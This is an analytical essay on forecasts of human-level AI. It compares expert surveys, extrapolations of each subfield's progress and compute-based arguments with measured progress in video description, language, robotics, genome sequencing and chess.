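The answers also depend on whether researchers are asked for a year or a probability. When researchers chose the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 50%, the median was 40 years away. When others gave the probability that it would exist in 40 years, the median was 30%. The results become absurd when this effect combines with the choice between asking about tasks and asking about jobs. For a point twenty years ahead, the median probability was 10% for machines that do all tasks better than humans and 0.01% for machines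 that do all jobs better.

The same effects came back in 2023. Researchers who named a year put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities implied 34. The gap between tasks and jobs was more than sixty years in all three rounds up to then. Grace and colleagues say that they don't know why, but they suggest several possible causes:

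- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Thinking through specific occupations first may have made full automation seem harder.
- People may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have estimated when employers would adopt the machines.

Both definitions included an instruction to think about feasibility, not adoption, so adoption could be the cause only if many researchers ignored it.

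The fraction question, like thinking through examples, starts from something concrete, in this case a subfield that the researcher knows well. If concreteness always pushed estimates later, the fraction answers should have implied a wait closer to the 90 years for all jobs than to the 40 for all tasks, but they didn't. But Grace and Salvatier asked the fraction question in only one form, so its answers may depend on wording as much as the dates do. Asking how much of the distance remains, for example, might give a different fraction.

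### What the agreement at 36 years is worth

The direct question about all tasks gave a median of 40 years from 2016, or 36 years from 2020. The fraction question also gave 36 years. This agreement is weak evidence for either method.

Extrapolating from the fractions gives the date when the median subfield roughly matches people at its own tasks. The direct forecasts are for high-level machine intelligence, which has to beat people at every task and do it more cheaply, so it should come later, perhaps much later. The direct forecasts can also allow for expected acceleration, which would make them earlier than a constant-rate extrapolation. These two differences may have roughly cancelled out by chance.

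The match also depends on who answered. Most of the researchers who estimated the fraction had spent under ten years in their subfield. A sample with more experienced researchers would have given a later date from the fractions, while the date from the direct question would probably have changed little, if the 2023 finding about experience also held in 2016. The match also depends on using the direct question that gave 40 years rather than the question about jobs, which gave 90.

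The two methods are also not independent. Both draw on the beliefs of researchers from the same two conferences, and someone who already expects human-level AI in forty years might pick a fraction that feels consistent with that. An error shared by the whole field would affect both answers.

The agreement does undermine the claim that people who think about past progress in their own subfield will always estimate that human-level AI is centuries away. Hanson's respondents did so, as did the veterans in the 2016 survey to a lesser extent, but the typical machine-learning researcher did not.

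### Later rounds

Repeating the fraction question after 2016 would be very useful, because it would show whether the estimates had changed with events. The later questionnaires probably did include it, since *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes almost all of the questions as identical to those of 2016, and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023) does the same for the following round. However, AI Impacts' main reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds include no fraction estimate.

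In 2023 researchers certainly answered the questions on either side of the one about the fraction of the distance covered, which asked what area they had worked in longest and whether progress had sped up. Most said it had. AI Impacts has published anonymised answers from both rounds, so anyone could look for the fractions and repeat the calculation. However, the median researcher in 2023 had spent only five years in their area, so a new estimate would rest on much shorter memories than Hanson's. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates and views on risk from the following round, but no fractions.

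The table shows the dates researchers gave directly for an even chance of machines that outperform people at all tasks, and of machines that could do all jobs. The figures for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

| Round | All tasks | Years ahead | All jobs | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
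| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

The 2016 date for all tasks is 2061 here rather than 2056 because the answers are combined differently. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, then averaged the curves, including those from people who had given probabilities for fixed years. The 2056 date comes from the simple median of 40 years, which leaves those people out. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

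Between 2016 and 2024, researchers' forecast of the time until AI could do all tasks fell from 45 years to 18. It would have fallen only to 37 if they had kept to their 2016 forecast date. Nearly all of the change in the date came after 2022, and more than two-thirds of it came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. From 2016 to 2022, the date for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the date for all jobs moved 26 years later.

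A change in the sample doesn't seem to explain the jump in 2023. That year AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. It is more puzzling that forecasts for specific tasks hardly moved. Both rounds asked when AI would manage 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. On average the dates came only one year closer, compared with 13 years for human-level AI, and for 11 of the tasks they moved further away. Some of the 13-year shift may therefore reflect a new general impression of AI, though a small change in what people expect soon could also imply a large change in what they expect later.

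AI Impacts collected the answers for the 2024 round in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, so they predate most of the progress of the past two years. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

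The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys a panel of AI experts over time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median expert on the panel predicted that by 2040 AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This forecast is about AI's effect on society, which could be very large before machines outperform people at every task, so it neither supports nor contradicts the 2042 date in the table.

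A small poll from October 2026 contains a new version of Grace's puzzle. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These groups overlap, so at least 17% of the researchers must have said both that AGI already exists or is at most five years away and that it still needs a fundamental breakthrough.

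## How past estimates compare with what happened

Most of the answers in Hanson's survey are now at least ten years old, so we can compare them with later results. A fair comparison has to use the subfield as researchers saw it at the start of the period. It also has to define human level as doing the subfield's tasks about as well as people do, not just beating them on one test.

We can check Mitchell's answer before 2392, because constant-rate extrapolation also gives the share of the distance that each subfield should have covered by 2026.

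| Subfield | Answer | Date of human level | Share covered by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 2093 | 33% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 2196 | 15% |
| Analogy (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 2392 | 8.5% |
| Grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | After 3990 | Under 1.6% |

If a subfield is much further along than the last column implies, either the researcher's fraction was too low or progress sped up. Suppose language processing reached human level this year, 13 years after Cardie answered. At constant speed, the right answer in 2013 would have been 20/33, or 61%. If her 20% was right, the field covered the other 80% in 13 years, about six times as fast as before. Both explanations fit the same date, so we can't tell from the date alone whether she misjudged the distance.

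We also can't judge the accuracy of the whole survey from a few subfields. Language is an obvious choice today because AI has made so much progress there, whereas hardly anyone would think of checking Hall's answer about computer-assisted training. Researchers have no settled measure of human level for any of these subfields, so the results depend on which test we use and which people we compare the software with.

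### Describing video in sentences

*Video In Sentences Out* (Barbu, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) described the system that had impressed Hanson at UAI. The software searched each frame for 25 kinds of object, such as people, balls and cars, and linked the detections into tracks. A statistical model matched the movement of those tracks to one of 48 verbs. The software then built a sentence around the verb, using a vocabulary of 118 words. The 749 test clips came from a collection that DARPA, the US defence research agency, had produced to show the same verbs.

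Nobody in Hanson's survey gave a fraction for this task, but we can treat the judges' two scores as fractions. They rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as salient, meaning that the sentence picked out something important. If software would have scored zero in 1992 and human level is 100%, the first score implies human level in 2067 and the second implies 2245. These dates are almost 180 years apart, though both scores are for the same system on the same clips. Sentences written by people wouldn't have scored 100% either, and Hanson quoted no score for them.

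At constant speed, about 45% of the sentences would be true by 2026. The best recent evidence is *Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* (Khedia, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Deccan AI. Each of six models wrote one-paragraph descriptions of 196 clips, most of them under 30 seconds. Trained annotators then accepted each paragraph as it stood or corrected it. On the 172 clips with a verdict for every model, the share accepted ranged from 54.1% for Qwen3.8-27B to 72.7% for Qwen3.8-Max.

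The improvement since 2012 is much larger than the rise from 27% to 73% suggests, because the standard is now far stricter. Typical paragraphs were 64 to 95 words long, depending on the model, and annotators rejected any with a single material mistake or omission. If each paragraph made ten independent claims, a model would need to get 94 to 97% of them right to have 54 to 73% of its paragraphs accepted. The models also had no fixed list of verbs to choose from, and the footage ranged from stock clips to first-person video of household activities.

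But even when annotators accepted the paragraph, they rejected at least one part of the timeline 35% of the time, and only about 43% of the descriptions passed both checks. Some of the mistakes were ones few people would make. In a clip of one person cleaning a tiled wall, Gemini 3.1 Pro mistook the person's two hands for two people and described them twisting a cloth together. The reviewer had to change 58 of the paragraph's 77 words.

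Khedia and colleagues tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so other systems may do better. They also didn't ask people to write descriptions for the annotators to judge in the same way. The annotators could spot the models' mistakes, but that is easier than writing a faultless paragraph.

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI descriptions of clips lasting about six seconds, rating them from 1 to 5 (best). Untrained crowdworkers' descriptions averaged 3.2 and AI drafts averaged 3.9. The AI drafts' average rose to 5.0 after trained experts found the errors and a model rewrote the text.

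Both comparisons are flawed, though. Experts had already labelled details such as camera movement for the models, while the crowdworkers had only a one-line instruction and wrote about a quarter as much. Cen and colleagues also used their own best annotators as raters and their own detailed rules as the standard, which favours descriptions written to those rules. Still, whether AI has reached human level at this task depends on whether we compare it with an ordinary person or with a filmmaker.

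*ELMA* (2026) reports a narrower comparison, in which people scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro at describing human movement. One expert wrote reference descriptions and three others checked them. Two human annotators averaged 0.904 for similarity in meaning to these references, against 0.874 for the model. The gap was wider for shared wording, at 0.317 against 0.172. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an older model, and the annotators may simply have phrased things more like the expert.

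Measures of shared wording are a poor guide to quality. Khedia and colleagues tested BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a description shares with reference texts, on pairs of one accepted and one rejected paragraph. It scored the accepted paragraph higher only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

This matters for estimating the speed of progress, because the longest series of results on identical clips uses such measures. *TRECVID 2024* (Awad, Fiscus and colleagues, 2025) reports results from yearly contests in which teams described the same 300 clips. The table shows the best scores of a team from Renmin University of China. CIDEr also measures shared wording but gives more weight to unusual phrases.

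| Year | BLEU | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.042 | 0.651 |
| 2022 | 0.113 | 0.850 |
| 2023 | 0.094 | 0.906 |
| 2024 | 0.144 | 0.933 |

The gains in CIDEr shrank every year, from 0.199 to 0.056 to 0.027. BLEU more than tripled over the period, although it fell in 2023 before rising by 0.050 in 2024, about 70% of its gain in the first year. Someone extrapolating from CIDEr would therefore expect a plateau, but there is no sign of one in the BLEU scores.

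Human ratings are better evidence, though the latest from this contest are three years old. In Butt, Awad and Graham (2023), *TRECVID 2023*, crowdworkers rated one-sentence descriptions from 0 to 100, and four sets written by people all scored higher than all five teams' systems.

Answering questions about a video tests understanding more directly. In *Video-MME-v2* (2026), a test built on videos averaging ten minutes, human experts scored 90.7 and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.4. The scoring widens the gap between them. The questions come in groups of four, and in many groups the score is the square of the share answered correctly, so three right answers out of four earn 56% of the marks. If every group worked that way and mistakes fell at random, the model would have answered about 66% of the questions correctly and the experts about 95%.

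The team had also tried draft questions on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and revised those that were too easy to guess, which may have lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score. A newer model, Kimi K3, scored 90.0 on the original Video-MME, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026). The two scores come from different models, but harder questions and stricter marking probably explain much of the difference.

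Software that describes video has therefore improved much faster than a constant rate from 2012 would imply. It still describes video less well than trained people, but probably better than some untrained people.

### Language

In the 1990s, language processing already included translation, summarising, extracting facts from text, answering questions and holding a conversation. A single large language model now does all of these. Cardie's answer implies that the field has covered only a third of the distance to human level by 2026, which is hard to reconcile with this progress. Kautz's 15% is even harder to reconcile with it.

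In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. People picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a humanlike character. They picked ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

Five minutes of conversation is a narrow test, and people disagree about how much it leaves out. Language models still state falsehoods fluently, and they do worse in languages with little written text to learn from. Critics doubt that producing the right words amounts to understanding them. A researcher who counts finished tasks will therefore give a higher estimate of the fraction of the distance covered than one who thinks the field's aim was understanding.

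But even a fairly sceptical figure implies a large acceleration. If language processing has now come 60% of the way, it would have covered 40 percentage points in the 13 years after Cardie's answer, three times the average speed she had estimated. It would have covered 50 points in the ten years after Kautz's answer, ten times the average speed he had estimated. Kautz had noticed faster progress in the five years before he answered, which was already a reason not to extrapolate his twenty-year average.

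### Analogy

Mitchell's answer is harder to check because researchers, including Mitchell herself, disagree about what the results mean. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters: if *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?

Mitchell and Martha Lewis then gave people and GPT models similar problems with the alphabet in a different order. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse. Mitchell and Lewis concluded that the models relied partly on having seen similar problems in training. Webb and his colleagues replied that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code solved the altered problems, so the models may have done worse because they had trouble counting along an unfamiliar alphabet.

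Both sides used models that are now several generations old. Later models have gone from a few percent to nearly full marks on some tests of abstract reasoning, which makes the estimate of 8.5% of the distance look far too low. But researchers in Mitchell's field also aimed to explain how people notice, without being given a puzzle, that two unlike situations have something in common. High scores on set problems don't measure progress toward that goal.

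### Grasping

The clearest numbers for grasping come from warehouse robots. In 2019 Jeff Mahler, Ken Goldberg and colleagues reported that their robot picked unfamiliar objects out of bins with over 95% reliability, at more than 300 picks an hour. By Amazon's own account, its touch-sensing Vulcan robot could in 2025 handle about 75% of the kinds of items in the company's warehouses, about as fast as its staff.

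Dollar's 1.6% would be absurdly low for picking items from shelves alone, but he was describing grasping and manipulation, which also include tying knots, peeling fruit and finding keys in a bag without looking. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of that ability warehouse picking represents. One person could say 5% and another 40%, so we can't use the results since 2014 to work out how far off his answer was. But he had already seen progress speed up, so it was never reasonable to read his views as implying a date of about 4000, which assumes a constant rate.

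### Sequencing a genome and driving a car

The Human Genome Project is a well-known example of progress that looked very slow until late in the schedule. It began in October 1990 with a plan to read all of the about three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years. The inventor Ray Kurzweil often says that scientists had read only 1% about halfway through, and that critics therefore expected the work to take centuries. Reports from 1998 put the share at a few percent, so the 1% figure is probably from slightly earlier.

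Whether 1% or 3% of the genome had been sequenced by spring 1998, halfway through the Human Genome Project's schedule, extrapolating at a constant rate would have greatly overestimated the time remaining. It would have given another 742 years from 1%, or 242 years from 3%. The project announced a draft in June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, five years after the halfway point. If the sequenced total had doubled every year, going from 3% to 100% would also have taken about five years.

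The Human Genome Project's early years were slow partly because it planned to spend them mapping the chromosomes and making sequencing cheaper. Full-scale sequencing of human DNA began only in 1999. By then, reading each million letters was much the same job as reading the last, so laboratories could go faster by buying more machines. Competition from a private company, Celera, also gave them a reason to hurry.

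The "complete" human genome sequence of 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't piece together. Scientists published the full sequence in 2022, after new machines made it possible to read much longer pieces of DNA. The share of the genome that had been read rose from a few percent to 92% in five years, but the last 8% took another nineteen years.

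Driverless cars had the opposite history, with quick progress early on and slow progress afterwards. Google began its project in 2009, and within a few years its cars had driven hundreds of thousands of miles with a person ready to take over. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use one within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, but none did. Someone who judged in 2015 that Google had covered 90% of the distance in six years would have expected it to finish in another eight months at the same rate.

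Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it was selling about 250,000 rides a week in parts of a few American cities. General Motors had by then stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the problem was still far from solved. He pointed to the small number of cars and to the remote staff who help them.

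Waymo's published crash data suggest that its cars are safer than human drivers in the places where they operate. But Waymo chooses those places, so whether driverless cars have passed human level depends on the definition. They have if it means driving more safely in those places, but they are still far from it if it means coping with almost any road, as a human driver can.

The last part was slow because the remaining mistakes became rarer and harder to find. A car that needs help once every 1,000 miles already drives 99.9% of miles alone. Showing that it needs help only once every 10,000 miles takes about ten times as much test driving. In the United States, someone dies in a crash a little more than once per 100 million miles, so a company needs an enormous amount of driving to show that its cars do better. More cars accumulate those miles faster, but each new city has its own roads,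 weather and driving habits.

The last part of a task tends to go faster than the first when the early years went into tools and the remaining work is more of the same. It tends to go slower when people do the easy cases first, or when the result is useless until failures are very rare. A kitchen robot that drops three plates in ten isn't much use, for example, though a search engine can work with video captions that are right 70% of the time.

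## What steady progress would imply about computing power

Between 1992 and 2012, the period that Hanson's first respondents looked back on, the price of computing fell by a factor of several hundred. If AI progressed steadily in those years, it did so while researchers' computers were becoming much more powerful. In 2021 Mark Xu, an AI safety researcher, wrote up an argument about this from interviews with Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI. They calculated how much computing power researchers would have by the date that a constant-rate extrapolation gives, and rejected the extrapolation because the amount was so large.

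### Plain and logarithmic scales

Xu and Shulman start with the example of savings. If $1 grows at 10% a year, it becomes $10 billion after about 241 years. It reaches $1 billion, ten percent of the goal, after about 217 years. Someone who multiplied that time by ten to estimate the total would get about 2,170 years, nine times the correct figure, because the other $9 billion takes only about 24 more years.

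Measuring progress on a linear dollar scale is a mistake because the money grows by multiplication. A logarithmic scale counts each tenfold increase as an equal step. Going from $1 to $10 billion takes ten of these steps, each lasting about 24 years, so $10 is 10% of the way and $1 billion is 90%.

| Year | Savings | Share on a plain scale | Total time it implies | Share on a logarithmic scale | Total time it implies |
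|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $10 | 0.0000001% | 24 billion years | 10% | 241 years |
| 121 | $100,000 | 0.001% | 12 million years | 50% | 241 years |
| 217 | $1 billion | 10% | 2,174 years | 90% | 241 years |

The right scale is the one on which progress is steady, and that isn't always the logarithmic scale. Someone who puts $1 under a mattress every year has $10 after ten years. On a logarithmic scale that is halfway from $1 to $100, which suggests a total of 20 years, but reaching $100 will take 100 years.

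### From 372 years to 10^76 operations

The 372-year estimate from Hanson's survey assumes that AI keeps up its past speed. Xu and Shulman assume that computing power keeps growing at its past rate too, and they apply that growth to the largest training run:

1. The world economy grows by 3.5% a year, and spending on the largest run grows with it. Over 372 years, 1.035^372 is more than 10^5.
2. The price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years. That happens 48 times in 372 years, so each dollar buys 10^48 times as much.
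3. Together, these multiply the computing power of the largest run by about 10^53.
4. OpenAI used about 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3, its language model of 2020. Multiplying by 10^53 gives 10^76 FLOP.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the argument, used a shortcut to calculate that if computing power grows 1,000-fold every twenty years, it grows by a factor of 1,000^(372/20), or about 10^56, in 372 years.

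The longer calculation uses cautious growth rates. They leave out any increase in the share of the economy that goes to AI, although Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez had found that the computing power used for the largest models grew about tenfold a year for several years. Developers passed 10^26 FLOP about five years after GPT-3. At Xu and Shulman's rates, this would have taken 21 years. The price trend also fits a longer record. William Nordhaus estimated that computers improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, mostly during the twentieth century. That is 12 to 14 tenfold increases, and the price trend of one every 7.7 years would produce 13 in a century.

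The same calculation works for the estimates from the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Xu and Shulman did it for the veterans' estimate of 142 years, and the last row shows the result for the whole sample.

| Years from 2020 | Growth in spending | Growth in computing per dollar | Largest training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 | 10^5 | 10^48 | 10^76 FLOP |
| 142 | 10^2 | 10^18 | 10^43 FLOP |
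| 36 | 3 | 50,000 | 10^28 FLOP |

### Comparison with evolution

Ajeya Cotra, in a 2020 report on the computing power needed to train AI that would transform the economy, estimated how much computation evolution used to produce people. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* defines this as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her reasoning. She assumed that our average ancestor had about as much brainpower as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Together they would have performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years (10^16 seconds).

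The 10^76 FLOP implied by the 372-year timeline is 10^35 times the estimate for evolution. Since evolution produced human intelligence, Xu and Shulman think it absurd that engineers would need so much more computation.

Cotra's figure could easily be wrong by a large factor. Sempere objects that it counts only the computation inside nervous systems. Anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' environment. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that her figure may be a vast underestimate. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors* uses thermodynamics to reach a lower estimate than hers, about 2 × 10^40.

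Evolution may also have been lucky. People can only ask the question on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on many others. Xu and Shulman doubt that this makes intelligence seem much easier to evolve than it is, partly because of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar abilities. But even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10^23, roughly the number of stars in the observable universe, repeating Earth's history that many times would take 10^64 FLOP, still a trillion times less than 10^76.

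Shah also compares the 10^76 operations with a physical limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth would be enough to erase about 10^55 bits. Ordinary chips erase many bits per operation, but even at one bit each, 10^76 operations would need 10^21 times as much energy as all that sunlight. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle get around the limit.

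These comparisons count very strongly against the 372-year estimate but much less against the veterans' estimate of 142 years, which implies only about 100 times as much computation as evolution used. Simulating the environment could easily require that much. Xu and Shulman call this result "more arguable" but still find it extremely high, because people can design things deliberately and evolution couldn't.

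At these growth rates, the largest training run would reach 10^41 FLOP about 124 years after 2020. If a researcher in 2020 said that the past twenty years had covered less than 14% of the distance, extrapolating at a constant rate would therefore put human-level AI at a date when the largest training run would use more computation than evolution did. Twelve of the fifteen answers Hanson received were below 14%.

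### Why the fraction would speed up

Xu and Shulman conclude that researchers' estimates of the fraction covered will rise faster as computing power grows, and that much of the perceived progress will come in the last few tenfold increases. The last 90% of the distance could then take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. They think this pattern also fits better with many researchers' reports that progress is accelerating, and with the earlier dates researchers give when asked directly.

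Xu and Shulman use chimpanzees as an analogy. If someone built an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities, most people would probably say it was a lot less than 90% of the way to human level. Yet chimpanzees appeared only after more than 99% of evolutionary time had passed and, by Xu and Shulman's count, after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. Someone judging evolution's progress by animals' abilities would have thought human-level intelligence was still far off.

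The figure for brain size depends on the scale. A chimpanzee's brain has about a third the volume of a human brain, so on a linear scale most of the growth was still to come. On a logarithmic scale running from a nematode's 302 neurons to a human's 86 billion, a chimpanzee, with roughly 28 billion, is 94% of the way. The logarithmic scale is the relevant one because Xu and Shulman ask how much ability each further multiplication of resources brings.

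The analogy works better for some subfields than others. Chimpanzees are far behind people at language, but they see about as well and are skilled at grasping things. Researchers in vision or grasping might rate a chimpanzee-level system at well over 90% of the way to human level, so the analogy gives them little reason to expect a late burst of progress. Much of the difference in reasoning comes from culture, since people learn from what earlier generations worked out. Language models learn from human writing from the start, so they may not go through anything like a chimpanzee stage.

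### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

Shah thinks the argument clearly refutes the 372-year estimate. He mentions the possible reply that nobody would know how to build AGI even with unlimited computing power, but he mostly disagrees with it. Xu sent Hanson a draft but got no response, so Hanson's view has to come from what he has said elsewhere.

Some of his remarks support the reply. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he argued that researchers couldn't yet solve all the small, messy problems that insects solve, so matching the hardware of an insect's brain isn't enough. Quartz quotes him as saying that AI "takes software, not just hardware".

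Chess offers good evidence for the importance of software. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an experiment which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994, several years before Deep Blue.

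However, programmers may have needed better hardware to find that program. Hanson suggests something similar in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, on Overcoming Bias. He was puzzled that hardware and algorithms improve at roughly the same rate, though large companies make hardware and many small groups work on algorithms. On one planning problem, calculations became 43 million times faster in 15 years, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms about 43,000. He favours the explanation that there are always plenty of ideas for better algorithms, but most are hard to test until computers get faster. He adds that people may already know of algorithms that only become useful on larger machines.

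There is some evidence of that in AI. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* attributes about half of recent progress to software, but notes that some software improvements bring larger gains at larger scales. One example is the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, the type behind today's language models.

If better hardware does drive progress in algorithms, Hanson can't easily dismiss Xu and Shulman's calculation by saying that computing power isn't what matters. That objection also gets weaker as computing power grows. At the growth rates Xu and Shulman use, researchers could run as much computation as all of evolution by about 2144, and could then search for intelligence by trial and error even if they still didn't understand it. Simulating the environment would take more computation, but even ten billion times as much would add only about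 70 years. So a lack of understanding is a poor explanation for a wait of nearly four centuries, though it could explain a wait of one or two.

### Growth that cannot continue

Xu and Shulman acknowledge that the calculation itself has a problem, because computing power can't grow by a factor of 10^53. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chips could perform about 100 times as many operations per joule with current kinds of technology, and about a million times as many near Landauer's limit. At a tenfold improvement every 7.7 years, a millionfold improvement takes only 46 years. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) notes that the best transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

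If computing per dollar also improves by only a factor of a million while spending grows with the economy for 372 years, the largest training run would use about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of what evolution used. That figure is no longer absurd, but "progress at past rates" now has two meanings, and neither gives Hanson a forecast he can easily defend.

- If it means the same progress every year whatever happens to hardware, the 372 years stand. But then AI has to keep its old speed for more than three centuries after chips stop improving, which is hard to square with Hanson's view that better hardware drives better algorithms. He even predicts in the same post that algorithms will improve more slowly once hardware does.
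- If it means the same progress for every doubling of computing power, the available growth covers only about a fifth of the remaining distance. Human-level AI would then never arrive by this route, unless reversible computing or a much larger economy supplied the rest.

Hanson sometimes measures the distance in doublings of the world economy instead. In a passage that Xu quotes, he counts about twenty doublings in three centuries, or growth by a factor of about a million. That is far less absurd than 10^53, but it ignores the increase in how much computing each dollar buys. He could justify ignoring it if cheaper chips contributed little to past progress in AI, but that again conflicts with his explanation of algorithms.

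Another reply to Xu and Shulman is that the 372-year estimate comes from one small sample, which Shah accepted when a commenter raised it. The 36-year estimate from the full 2016 survey implies a much lower 10^28 FLOP. But many of those researchers were describing a few years in which the computing power used for the largest models grew about tenfold annually, and continuing that growth for 36 years would give 10^59 FLOP. Xu and Shulman therefore think even the shorter estimates depend on growth that can't last, though they still expect perceived progress to speed up as AI approaches human level.

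### Steady gains from exponential growth

Hanson's argument that exponentially improving machines would displace workers only gradually depends on how much jobs differ in the computing power they require. In *Lognormal Jobs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that this requirement follows a bell curve across jobs on a logarithmic scale.

But a bell curve implies that progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle and slow again at the end. Econlib (2011) made this point in response to similar remarks by Hanson, noting that the bottom of a long S-curve can look like a straight line. A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that many jobs might need a similar amount of computing power, because seeing and moving already use a large part of the brain. Machines could then take over those jobs within about a decade of each other. Hanson replied that most jobs probably don't use most of a brain.

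Thompson and colleagues provide actual measurements from five fields where computing power grew exponentially. The performance figures rose roughly in a straight line:

- Chess programs gained 242 Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, for each tenfold increase in computing power.
- Go programs gained 246.
- The average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit per tenfold increase. It went from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017.
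- Protein-structure predictions gained 6.7 points out of 100, though this comes from only five systems.
- BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling rose by 43 percentage points, after an adjustment for the easier sites running out.

Thorstad uses these results to argue that exponential growth in hardware brings at best linear growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

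The results support steady progress per doubling, with some reservations. Software improved over the same years, so the straight lines don't isolate the effect of hardware. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws, in which each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies performance by a fixed factor, and these fitted about as well. The lines also can't continue forever. Nine more tenfold increases would bring the error in weather forecasts to zero, which is impossible because small errors in measuring today's weather grow over time.

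The choice of scale matters here too. A difference of 400 Elo points means the stronger player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale, so steady gains in Elo look very different when measured by results. Thompson and colleagues found that chess programs improved by an average of 37.6 Elo points a year. The table shows how a program improving at that rate would do against a world champion whose strength stayed the same.

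| Years before it catches up | Elo points behind | Share of points it would score |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 800 | 1% |
| 11 | 400 | 9% |
| 5 | 200 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose a programmer had worked on the chess program for thirty years by the time it was 400 points behind. Judging by results, the programmer might say it had covered 18% of the distance, since it scored 9% and needed 50%. At a constant rate, the rest would take another 135 years, but it took 11. The chess record therefore fits both Hanson's claim that exponential hardware growth brings steady gains and Xu and Shulman's claim that the fraction of the distance people think has been covered will jump near the end.

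If researchers do think in something like Elo points, an answer of 5% is very pessimistic. Going from a chess beginner at 1,000 points to a world champion at 2,850 takes fewer than eight tenfold increases in computing power, at 242 points each. Xu and Shulman's rates give about 2.9 tenfold increases in twenty years. If those cover only 5% of the distance, the whole distance takes 58 tenfold increases. Understanding language is surely harder than playing chess, but for 5% to be right, it would have to require an increase in computing power 10^50 times as large.

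## Test scores as a measure of the distance covered

A test puts every system on the same scale, unlike researchers' personal estimates. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a test-based AGI Score that runs from 0 to 100%, with 100% meaning AGI by their definition. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. If scores keep rising at the same rate, a system will reach 100% in a few years.

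### How the AGI Score works

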